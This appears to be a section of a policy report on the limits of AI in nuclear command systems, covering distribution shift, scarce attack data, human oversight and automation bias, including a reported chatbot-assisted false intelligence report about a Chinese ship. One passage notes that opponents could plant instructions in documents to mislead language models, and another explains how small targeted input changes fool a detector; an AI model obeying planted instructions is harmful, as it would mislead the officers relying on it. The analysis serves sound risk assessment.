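The rate also varies within a product line. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it had fallen from 92% in GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, but two months later the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%. The firm changed the question set in October, though GPT-6 Astra's own rate barely moved. Carbon's rate is 4% on a medium reasoning setting and 11% on a high one. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, so a low rate does not indicate broad knowledge.

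None of these percentages applies directly to a command centre. A model summarising reports has the relevant text in its prompt, so it should invent less. But many questions in a crisis, such as why an opponent has just moved its submarines, have no settled answer, unlike the test questions, and a model with a high guessing rate may well answer them anyway.

When a model writes plans, the corresponding failure is a plan that can't work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes an Air Force exercise in which AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. If checking a plan took as long as the staff needed to write one, checking all ten would take about 53 minutes, longer than a missile's flight from Russia.

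### Inputs built to mislead

An opponent can deliberately cause distribution shift by looking for inputs that a model gets wrong. Such inputs almost never arise by chance, so they hardly affect the average error in a test, however large the test.

Small changes to an input can be enough to change a model's answer because the model adds up so many of them. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel mostly cancels out, typically moving the total by 0.1 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.1. An opponent who knew the weights could also change each pixel by only 0.1, but choose the direction of each change so that they all lowered the total, moving it by 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 10. With the confidence formula above, this would lower a launch's score from *s* = 3 to *s* = −7, and the confidence from 95% to 0.1%.

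An opponent can use decoys, fires or coverings to change the scene a satellite captures, though it normally can't edit the image's pixels. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting misses more than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they are reading as one stream of text, so an opponent may be able to mislead them by planting instructions in a document.

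A state preparing a first strike would want the other side's model to miss the attack. It would have little reason to set off a false alarm and invite retaliation, but a third party might have a reason to do so.

### What the remedies guarantee

Engineers have four main remedies. Each comes with a guarantee only under an assumption:

| Remedy | What it can guarantee | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
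| Larger and more varied training data | With matching tests, a known average error across the conditions in the data | Future cases come from those conditions, in known proportions |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | A known rate of false flags on familiar inputs | Familiar inputs stay as they were (and nothing is guaranteed about unfamiliar ones) |
| Abstaining when confidence is low | A known error rate among the answers the model does give | Future cases resemble the test data |
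| Combining several models | Fewer errors than one model makes | The models' errors are largely independent |

More varied training data is the most dependable of these, because it turns some unfamiliar cases into familiar ones. Adding snow and damaged tanks to Maven's training images would probably have fixed those two problems. But broad training still leaves gaps. For *OODBench*, Lin and colleagues collected about 40,000 yes-or-no questions on photographs of objects that were incidental to the scene or in an unusual form. Ten leading models that handle both images and text did notably worse on these than on ordinary examples. Some of the drop comes from the method, since the team selected pictures that other models had scored as poor matches for their labels. Even so, the objects were mostly common ones, and the models had trained on enormous collections of images.

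Simulation can add variety where recordings are scarce, as they are for nuclear attacks. The guarantee then covers the simulator's version of an attack.

Developers may also be unable to predict how much accuracy a model will lose. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods that estimate a model's accuracy on new data without correct labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differed from the training data. The methods worked for some artificial changes, such as adding digital noise to pictures, but not across the full range of real-world changes. A military that tested its detector by adding noise to old recordings could therefore be wrongly reassured about its accuracy in real use.

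Results on detecting unfamiliar inputs seem to conflict. Researchers usually score a detector by the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that existing detectors keep high scores on standard tests. But when Li and colleagues trained a model on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a common detection method scored 0.537.

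The difference depends mostly on how closely the new inputs resemble the training data. The standard tests include butterflies and handwritten digits, which look little like the training pictures. Dogs look like cats, and training had not required the model to learn the features that tell them apart. A new missile is likely to resemble an old one more than butterflies or digits resemble the training pictures.

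Li and colleagues also tested whether a better detector could solve this. They gave a simple classifier examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar images, as represented inside four larger models, which is help no real detector would have. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images, so the representations lacked the information needed to do so. Using only the most useful features improved a standard method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those features differed from one unfamiliar dataset to the next, so a developer would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar data would look like.

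Even a detector that works may reveal little about what kind of unfamiliar input it has found. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, different kinds of unfamiliar input received heavily overlapping scores. A flag might mean a failing sensor, an unusual fire or a new weapon. When a familiar signal comes to mean something different, the detector may miss the change because the input still looks normal.

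A real nuclear attack would itself be unfamiliar, so a system that withholds judgement on anything unfamiliar may do so during the one event it exists to detect. If engineers loosen the setting to prevent this, the system will also stop withholding judgement on some events that are unfamiliar but harmless.

Abstaining works for ordinary factual questions. About 96% of the answers Argon commits to are correct, compared with about 79% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Argon leaves about half of the questions without a full answer. In a command centre, someone else would then have to answer within minutes. The decision to abstain also depends on the model's confidence, which can be wrong in the way Simpson described.

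Combining models helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. If five models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. As with two warning sensors, the gain shrinks when errors have a common cause, and models that share training data are most likely to fail together on inputs missing from that data. Disagreement between models can still be a useful warning. The two classifiers in the earlier meteor example fitted their training data equally well but gave the meteor scores of 0.77 and 0.38, so an officer who saw both scores would have known that something was unusual. But they disagreed only because training happened to produce two different solutions. Li and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor larger models and datasets remove the basic problem, because a model that learns only to separate known categories does not learn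 to recognise inputs that belong to none of them.

A more cautious approach is to use models only where people can check the result. General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's effort to connect its battle networks, argued for this in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, because in narrow uses operators still have a good idea of what the output should look like. Herbert Lin similarly argues that people can recognise bad outputs only if they have some ground truth to test them against. An analyst can often check a satellite photograph against a second picture, but the final confirmation of a nuclear attack warning comes only when a weapon explodes.

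### Scripted rules also fail on surprises

Scripted rules fail on unforeseen events too. During the Iraq war in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew fired, killing both men aboard. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Royal Air Force's inquiry blamed a combination of factors, including how the Patriot classified targets, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation.

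The notation above also applies to scripts. Engineers choose a script's thresholds by looking at past cases, which come from *P*, so its error under *Q* can be as large as a learned model's. Under mild shifts, it can easily be larger. A learned model that weighs many features may still recognise a missile when one of them looks odd, while a script that requires every feature to pass its threshold will reject it.

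Engineers can test a short script, but they can also read it to work out what it will do in a case that has never occurred. With a learned model they have only tests, and its result in one unfamiliar case is weak evidence of how it will handle the next.

Scripts are also easier to repair than trained models. After an accident, engineers can change one threshold in a script and usually work out which other cases the change affects. Retraining a model on the accident adjusts many parameters and may alter its answers on cases it used to get right, so engineers have to test it again from the start. Scripts are also less likely to give false reassurance, because a simple threshold produces an alert with no percentage beside it. Officers who see such an alert know they still have to judge how likely it is to be true, whereas they may mistake a model's "99%" for that probability.

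## Why real-world data on nuclear attacks and crises are scarce

An officer needs a record of earlier alarms, and what each turned out to be, to judge how far to trust a warning that shows 99% confidence. There are thousands of records of missile launches but none of a large nuclear attack, and historians still disagree about how to interpret the few nuclear crises that have occurred.

### What the record contains

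| Kind of event | How much data exists | What the data leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile tests and space launches | More than 1,000 launches a year | Hundreds of long-range missiles launched at once |
| Tests and exercises of command systems | A few a year of each main type in the United States | Enemy action |
| False alarms of an attack | A handful in public, an unknown number in secret files | Most of the causes and near misses |
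| Nuclear crises | Perhaps ten, depending on the definition | How close each came to nuclear use |
| Large nuclear attacks | None | Everything |

Data on missile and space launches are good. US infrared satellites detected more than 1,000 of these launches in 2020, according to the blog Weapons and Warfare. Some were real attacks, including more than a dozen missiles that Iran fired at American forces in Iraq that January. CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)* reports that the satellites also detect thousands of other events a year, such as fires and explosions. A US intelligence centre keeps a catalogue of missile and aircraft signatures.

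There are fewer tests of the command system itself. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes the rules for them, which US Strategic Command issued in June 2020. Missile crews simulate a launch twice a year, up to and including the turn of the keys. About once a year, an airborne command post launches a real test missile. Another exercise checks the radio link between these aircraft and the silos, which is graded green if it works 99% of the time and red if it works less than 96% of the time. Strategic Command blacked out many of the statistical requirements before releasing the document, and the test results remain secret.

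The rules sensibly call for a random sample of deployed weapons, but they define a weapon's reliability as "excluding the effects of enemy action". Hayes cites a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, who thought peacetime tests were a poor guide to how the command system would perform in a nuclear war. Explosions would block radio signals, relays would disappear, backup batteries would run down and crews would improvise. Carter concluded that nobody could sum up these effects in one meaningful probability.

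The public record of false alarms consists mostly of the American cases of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet one of 1983. Nuclear crises have little in common. The 1962 crisis was over missiles in Cuba, while in 1999 India and Pakistan fought in the mountains at Kargil, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Propeller-driven aircraft carried out the only two nuclear attacks, both in 1945, against a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

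### Why the record stays thin

Real-world data are scarce because nuclear attacks and crises are, fortunately, rare. Waiting for more data will not solve the problem. If a serious crisis happens once a decade, a century adds only ten cases, each with different leaders and weapons.

Secrecy keeps even existing records from people who could use them, including people inside the same government. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed how US agencies had handled the "war scare" of the early 1980s, when some Soviet leaders seem to have feared an American first strike. By 1988 the agencies had accepted reports of this fear as reliable, but they put the finding in an annex that fewer people could read than the secret estimate itself. A more widely circulated estimate that December repeated the agencies' earlier doubts. The FBI had noticed Czechoslovak spies searching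 aggressively for signs of US war preparations, but this information did not reach the agencies' joint analysis.

Many officials also told the board that they could not match secret US military activity with Soviet moves that might have been responses to it. A model trained only on the Soviet half of such a record could easily learn to treat a reaction to a US exercise as an unprovoked step towards war.

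Opponents hide what they do, change their behavior once they learn what the other side is watching, and plant false evidence. The FBI told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that some American double agents had passed on material that could suggest the United States was planning a pre-emptive attack, so Soviet records of American intentions may have included documents chosen by American agencies. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that no state will reveal the true capabilities of its military AI either, so rival systems will probably first interact in a live crisis.

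New equipment makes old records less useful. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, a series that dates from the 1970s, and prepared to field a new warning network. Decades of recordings from the old satellites still show what rockets look like, but the new network uses different sensors. War also changes which sensors are available. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that Iran hit radars and satellite communications at US bases in five Gulf states in 2026. A model that had always received data from a particular radar might have to work without it just when an attack became more likely.

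Finally, states are deliberately vague about what would make them use nuclear weapons. The United States has never promised not to use them first, France does not define the "vital interests" it would defend with them, and Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Vagueness helps deterrence because opponents who do not know what would trigger a nuclear attack may be more cautious. But it also prevents researchers from telling how close a crisis that ended peacefully came to nuclear use, and even the leaders involved may not know what they would have done.

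The events of November 1983 are hard to label, even though they are well studied. Soviet air forces raised their alert level while NATO was rehearsing the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. US intelligence estimates in 1984 played down the danger, but the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in 1990 that at least some Soviet leaders had really feared an attack. Colom Piella (2024) argues in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* that there was no nuclear crisis. A developer adding the episode to a training set would have to decide which of these assessments was right.

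### How much a clean record proves

Scarce data are a bigger problem for testing a model than for training it. A model that learned from other sources might cope well with its first nuclear attack, but it would be difficult to show this beforehand.

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

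(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without failure | Highest failure rate consistent with the record |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% (the approximation gives 30%) |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

A system that handled all ten of the world's nuclear crises without failing could still have a failure rate of about one in four. A single failure during testing would raise the number of trials needed to show a rate below one in a million to about 4.7 million.

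The rule of three is useful for interpreting official reassurances. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. If each month is a trial, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/27, or about 11% a month. Counting the same period as roughly 820 days gives a bound of 3/820 a day, which adds up to about the same risk over a month. More importantly, all 27 months were peaceful, so they do not bound the failure rate in a war.

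Engineers can reduce the number of trials by testing parts separately. If two sensors must both report an attack, and each passes 3,000 trials without a false alarm, their combined false-alarm rate is about one in a million after 6,000 trials, provided that their errors are independent. Checking the combined rate directly would take three million trials.

Data on human crews are also scarce, because nobody has watched thousands of officers handle real nuclear attacks. People, like machines, misjudge new situations. PFIAB quotes a 1983 CIA review of failed intelligence estimates, which found that each failure involved a break with past events. The scarcity of data therefore prevents a state from showing that a machine is reliable enough to replace people, but it does not show that people are better at recognising an attack.

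### The comparison with driverless cars

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that wrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made the best-known version of this argument in a public debate. He pointed out that self-driving cars have abundant data and still sometimes run into parked cars, fire trucks and concrete barriers. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked. "Thankfully, we don't have one," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*.

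Scharre also said that AI systems cannot adapt to novelty, which now looks too strong because current models solve many problems that differ from anything in their training data. His point about data still holds, because a more capable model does not make up for the missing real-world trials. He also cautioned that a warning system could be accurate for years in peacetime, leading people to trust it, and then fail in its first crisis.

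Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, is now a better example than the one Scharre had. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

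On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days later, California's regulator barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused its freeway rides nationwide. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrections, but the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

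The two sets of facts are compatible. For a type of failure that had never happened, 270 million representative miles would give an upper bound of about one failure per 90 million miles. But few of those miles run past a freeway closure. If one in 100,000 did (an invented figure), the cars would have met 2,700 closures, and even if they had handled every one correctly, the failure rate could still be up to one in 900 closures. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways only in November 2025, so its total is better evidence about city streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions.

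A nuclear command system has no equivalent of the 270 million miles, and it would not get the second chance that Waymo had after May. Scharre's critics could point out that the cars do much better than people on average, and that a society may reasonably accept a few strange failures in return. That tradeoff works when each failure affects one road, but not when one failure could start a nuclear war.

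### What could stand in for the missing data

Simulated sensor data are the most obvious substitute for recordings of real attacks. A simulator can calculate the paths and heat of a thousand missiles, place them over real recordings of clouds and fires, and label every frame correctly. Engineers can check much of the simulation against data from real launches. They also have measurements of flashes and radio disturbance from the atmospheric nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union ended in 1963.

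Simulated attacks leave out conditions that the simulator's designers didn't think of, such as an unfamiliar decoy or the combined effect of jamming and damaged radars. Suppose that a detector catches all of three million simulated attacks, but there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would blind the detector in a real attack. The chance of missing a real attack is then still about 1%, which is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate that the test seems to show. Another three million runs of the same simulator would not reduce that chance, because they would have the same omission.

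Unlike sensor simulations, wargames involve people making choices under pressure. They can show which options a team overlooks or how officers misread a message. But a developer who uses them as training data has to assume that players behave as leaders would with millions of lives at stake. Data from a hundred teams playing one scenario is also closer to data from one crisis than from a hundred, because every team responds to the same scenario writer's idea of how a war might begin.

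Live exercises are more realistic than tabletop games and yield better data, but they are risky because they look more like preparation for an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) heard that during Able Archer some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

Conventional wars have produced an enormous amount of real data, including years of Ukrainian drone footage showing real enemies amid mud, smoke and camouflage. The footage could help a model find a mobile missile launcher under a net. It is much less useful for early warning, because a drone a few hundred metres above a trench records very different images from an infrared satellite. Singer points out in the AI Frontiers essay that data from Iraq and Afghanistan are a poor guide even to today's conventional wars. Data from missile strikes, such as Iran's in 2020, are a closer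 match, but using them assumes that a nuclear attack would resemble a conventional one with more missiles.

A state could also fine-tune a general model on its classified files. A few thousand documents might be enough to teach it the vocabulary, procedures and equipment of a command centre. The files might also describe false alarms unknown to the public.

But the files mostly record what analysts believed, and some of it was wrong. In March 1989 an official US commentary said that the 1984 estimates and the 1988 one had "reached the same broad conclusions", although the 1984 estimates had played down the Soviet war scare and the 1988 one had accepted it. Training on all three documents would teach a model the official style but not which judgement was correct. Fine-tuning can also use up the few known cases, because developers who train a model on five false alarms cannot then test it fairly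 on them. If they keep the five for testing instead and the model gets them all right, its true failure rate could still be 45%.

### RYAN, a prediction nobody could check

The Soviet Union tried to predict a nuclear attack without any examples of one. As part of a wider programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", the KGB used a computer model called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American power. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which relied on intelligence reports and had not seen the model's data, describes it as having 40,000 weighted elements. The KGB reportedly took these from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 influenced the wider RYAN programme, according to a CIA monograph (1997).

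The model set American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 desirable, while a score below 40 meant dangerous inferiority. About 200 KGB employees fed in new data, and monthly reports went to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

The score depended on how much weight each factor received, and there was no data to show which weights were right. Suppose, in an invented example with only two factors, that the Soviet Union had 80% of American military strength and 30% of American economic strength. If the military counts for 30% of the total and the economy for 70%, the score is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45, close to the danger line of 40. If the weights are reversed, the score is 65, which is safe. Analysts would normally choose between the two sets of weights by checking which had given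 lower scores before past attacks. But the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, so every quiet month fitted both sets equally well. There was no better evidence for setting the danger line at 40.

The KGB also asked its officers abroad to watch for signs of an attack. The Stasi's *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), an East German copy of the KGB's list, covers political and military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) mentions entries on activity in the White House parking lot and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives. Some entries were sensible, such as the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war.

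The people running the programme saw part of the problem. In August 1984 the KGB's Lev Shapkin told East German colleagues that a real attack might not set off every indicator, because about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. He proposed listing only the signs that an attacker could not avoid giving (Wolf, 1984, *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*). This was reasonable advice, but the KGB had no past attack to study, so it had to guess which signs those were.

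The reports were not independent evidence either. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said officers abroad had to send alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Blank (2021), in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, treats this as a warning about predictive models in general, because RYAN failed to predict American intentions and reinforced the fears that had led the KGB to build it.

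That may overstate the programme's role in the war scare. Colom Piella argues that RYAN began in 1979 as a study of computers in intelligence work, only started to become operational in 1984, and may never have been fully operational. Wolf's note supports this for the indicator network, since in August 1984 the KGB's coordinating division was a month old and its structure was still tentative. The note doesn't show when leaders began receiving the computer model's scores. PFIAB could not tell how far the scores influenced the Politburo, though it thought leaders trained as engineers might have found them persuasive.

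RYAN had no way to detect its own errors, and its monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. A modern learned model could process far more indicators and find subtler patterns, but it would still have no examples of the kind of attack it was meant to predict. SCSP and CETaS's *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (2025), a joint American and British study of AI forecasts of geopolitical events, lists scarce and inconsistent data first among the challenges, followed by the difficulty of modelling individual leaders' decisions.

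### Functions that do not need attack data

Much of a nuclear command system's work does not involve recognising an attack. For example, a model that predicts when a silo's generator will break down can learn from thousands of ordinary breakdowns, and technicians soon find out whether its predictions were right. Singer observes that most military uses of AI are in such support roles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) names communications and early warning as areas where AI could help nuclear command.

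Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who debated Scharre, argued that computers should do the pattern recognition and flight-path calculations for missile warning if they can do them faster. Launch records support using computers for detection. At 1,000 launches a year, a detector that missed none for three years would have a miss rate below about 0.1% for launches of that kind. Analysts can also check flight-path predictions against where each test missile lands.

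These functions still need testing for wartime conditions. Software that routes messages around faults can be tested on real faults every week in peacetime, but those faults will rarely include the loss of half the network at once. Engineers can disconnect relays in an exercise to see how the software performs, and keep a simple scripted route as a backup. A detector's record on single launches does not show how well it would handle many missiles and decoys at once, and an officer cannot learn from it why somebody launched.

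## What human oversight requires and how it fails with a person present

Because nobody can test a model on real nuclear attacks, governments rely on a person to check its output before anything irreversible happens. This check helps only if the person can notice a mistake and stop it. A person at the console can read the screen and press "approve" without being able to do either.

### Four conditions

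Human oversight is a person's real ability to understand, check and stop what a system is about to do. In a nuclear command system, that person needs at least the authority to refuse, time to use it, information that does not all come from the same machine, and enough understanding to doubt what the machine reports.

Imagine that a warning model wrongly reports an attack to a duty officer, who can approve the report or reject it. A separate radar has detected nothing, and its log is in the next room. If all four conditions hold, the officer fetches the log, sees that it is empty, knows that real missiles would have appeared in it by now, and rejects the report. Now remove one condition at a time:

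| What is missing | Why the officer approves the false report |
| --- | --- |
| Authority | Standing orders require approval of any warning above 95% confidence |
| Time | The officer has 20 seconds, and fetching the log takes three minutes |
| Independent information | The log on the officer's screen comes from the same model, which has filled in the tracks it expected |
| Understanding | The officer reads the empty log but does not know whether missiles should have appeared in it yet |

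In all four cases, the official record would state that a human had reviewed the warning.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines effective oversight more generally, as requiring causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change the outcome, which covers authority and time. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, which covers the other two conditions in the table. The last two requirements concern the person. An exhausted or panicking officer may lack self-control, and one whose career would suffer more from delaying a real warning than from passing on a false one may lack fitting intentions.

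People seem to notice when their role gives them no real choice. In an experiment on supervising drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker link between their own actions and a crash.

Two numbers can describe how much a human reviewer adds. Let *a* be the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer approves, and *b* the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer approves. A perfect reviewer has *a* = 100% and *b* = 0%. If *a* and *b* are equal, the reviewer's approval carries no information about whether the machine is right.

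In the earlier example of two independent sensors, half of the double alarms were genuine. If an officer approves 95% of the genuine alarms and 95% of the false ones, half of the approved alarms are still false. If the officer approves 95% of the genuine alarms but only 20% of the false ones, 95 / (95 + 20), or about 83%, of the approved alarms are genuine. If the officer distrusts the machine and approves only 20% of both kinds, half of the approved alarms are again false, and the officer also blocks 80% of the genuine ones.

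### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and an analyst had used AI to prepare it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous people familiar with it.

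*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of the incident. A Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the mistake and called the operation off.

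The four sources did not all vouch for every part of this. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages in which CNN attributed the main claims:

| Claim | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| US forces made plans to intercept the ship | All four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of them |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
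| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The claim that it almost started a war is therefore one person's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been dangerous, but nobody knows how China would have responded.

According to the AFP report in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying and did not specify where it was bound. The published accounts do not identify the chatbot or give the analyst's question. The chatbot could have invented the components, misread an ambiguous entry or relied on bad intelligence. Keating's *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) adds that it is unclear how the error came to light. Officials "dug deeper", but CNN's published account does not explain why.

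The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. Their letter cites public reports and mentions only a "potential" AI hallucination, so the public case still depends on CNN's four sources.

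### Did human review work?

There is a good argument that it did. Nobody boarded the ship. Officials had the authority to cancel the operation, enough time to check, access to the intelligence behind the report, and enough understanding to see that the chatbot was wrong. False intelligence reports are also much older than AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from.

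But the analyst was also a human in the loop, and passed the error on. The people who circulated the report and planned the operation apparently missed it too, until armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials discovered that AI had helped to write the report only when they investigated, which suggests the report didn't disclose this. The report's familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. Schneider thinks AI makes the old problem worse, because an officer can more easily be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

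Adding reviewers helps less than it seems when they all read the same polished document. Suppose four people each have a 50% chance of catching an error. If their chances are independent, the error gets past all four only one time in 16. If the last three see only the first person's finished report, and nothing in it looks suspicious, the error might get through nearly half the time.

The right reading depends mostly on why the officials looked again. If somebody has to check the original intelligence before every boarding, the operation may never have been as close to happening as it seemed with aircraft already in the air. If they looked again only because one person happened to be suspicious, the same report might have led to a boarding on another day. CNN's account fits both explanations. Either way, a late check worked after earlier ones had failed, and a president with seven minutes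 to decide how to respond to a missile warning might not have time for a late check.

### How strongly people follow a machine

Keating calls the ship case a textbook example of *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The bias can lead them to act on a wrong output, or to miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. Keating may be right about the analyst, but nobody has reported whether the analyst had contrary evidence to overlook. Experiments can test for the bias more directly, because researchers control what the participants see.

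In one small experiment, a student put 113 people in roughly the position of Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the 1983 false alarm. They had 1 minute and 45 seconds for each of five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. They read 25 warning indicators, estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some also received a risk assessment that they believed came from a specialised AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

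In the fifth, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. These are the shares of participants who launched one:

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike |
| --- | --- |
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, with no failure in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice, with one obvious failure in the first four crises | 9.1% |

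The percentages correspond to 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With groups this small, the effect of the reliable AI could plausibly be from about 5 to 41 percentage points. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from deference to advisers in general.

Real officers might do better because they would try harder with lives at stake. They might also do worse, because they would be under far more stress and might have had years of good experience with the system instead of four short rounds.

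Trust in AI appears to depend on familiarity with it, but does not simply rise or fall as familiarity grows. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a national-security identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An officer who has just finished a short introductory course might therefore be a worse reviewer than one who has never used the system.

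In the most relevant comparison with soldiers, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point had better calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. The paper treats this as initial evidence that training and habit can help, but the difference could also come from who applies to West Point and gets in. It calls for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- or late-career officers, who are more like the people in a warning centre.

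People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Saltini and Pan (2024) warn in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that operators who distrust an AI entirely may hesitate when speed is critical. Spending three of the available seven minutes rechecking a correct warning makes the decision harder. Training that only teaches suspicion could therefore lower *a*, the share of correct outputs people approve, by as much as it lowers *b*, the share of wrong ones. The AI was wrong in the final crisis of the North Korea experiment, so we can't tell whether people who had seen it fail would also have rejected a correct warning.

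Chatbots may affect judgement differently from a simple risk score because they give reasons and respond to what the user seems to think. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which users relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. According to a Princeton paper, the default behaviour of a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. An analyst who already suspects a ship of smuggling could easily come away from such a conversation more certain without having learned anything new about the cargo.

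### Reviewing reliable machines

A reviewer gets little practice at catching errors when the machine makes few. If a model is wrong once in a thousand outputs and an officer reviews ten a day, the officer will encounter an error about once every 100 days. On the other days, careful checking finds nothing, and the officer may well stop checking carefully.

This may not matter much in ordinary work. Suppose an older machine is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, leaving errors in 2% of cases. If a newer machine is wrong 1% of the time, the result is better even if its reviewer has stopped checking.

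The calculation holds only if the newer machine keeps its 1% error rate. In a nuclear crisis, events may differ so much from the training data that the machine errs far more often, and by then the reviewer is out of the habit of checking. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuition they need to spot rare exceptions.

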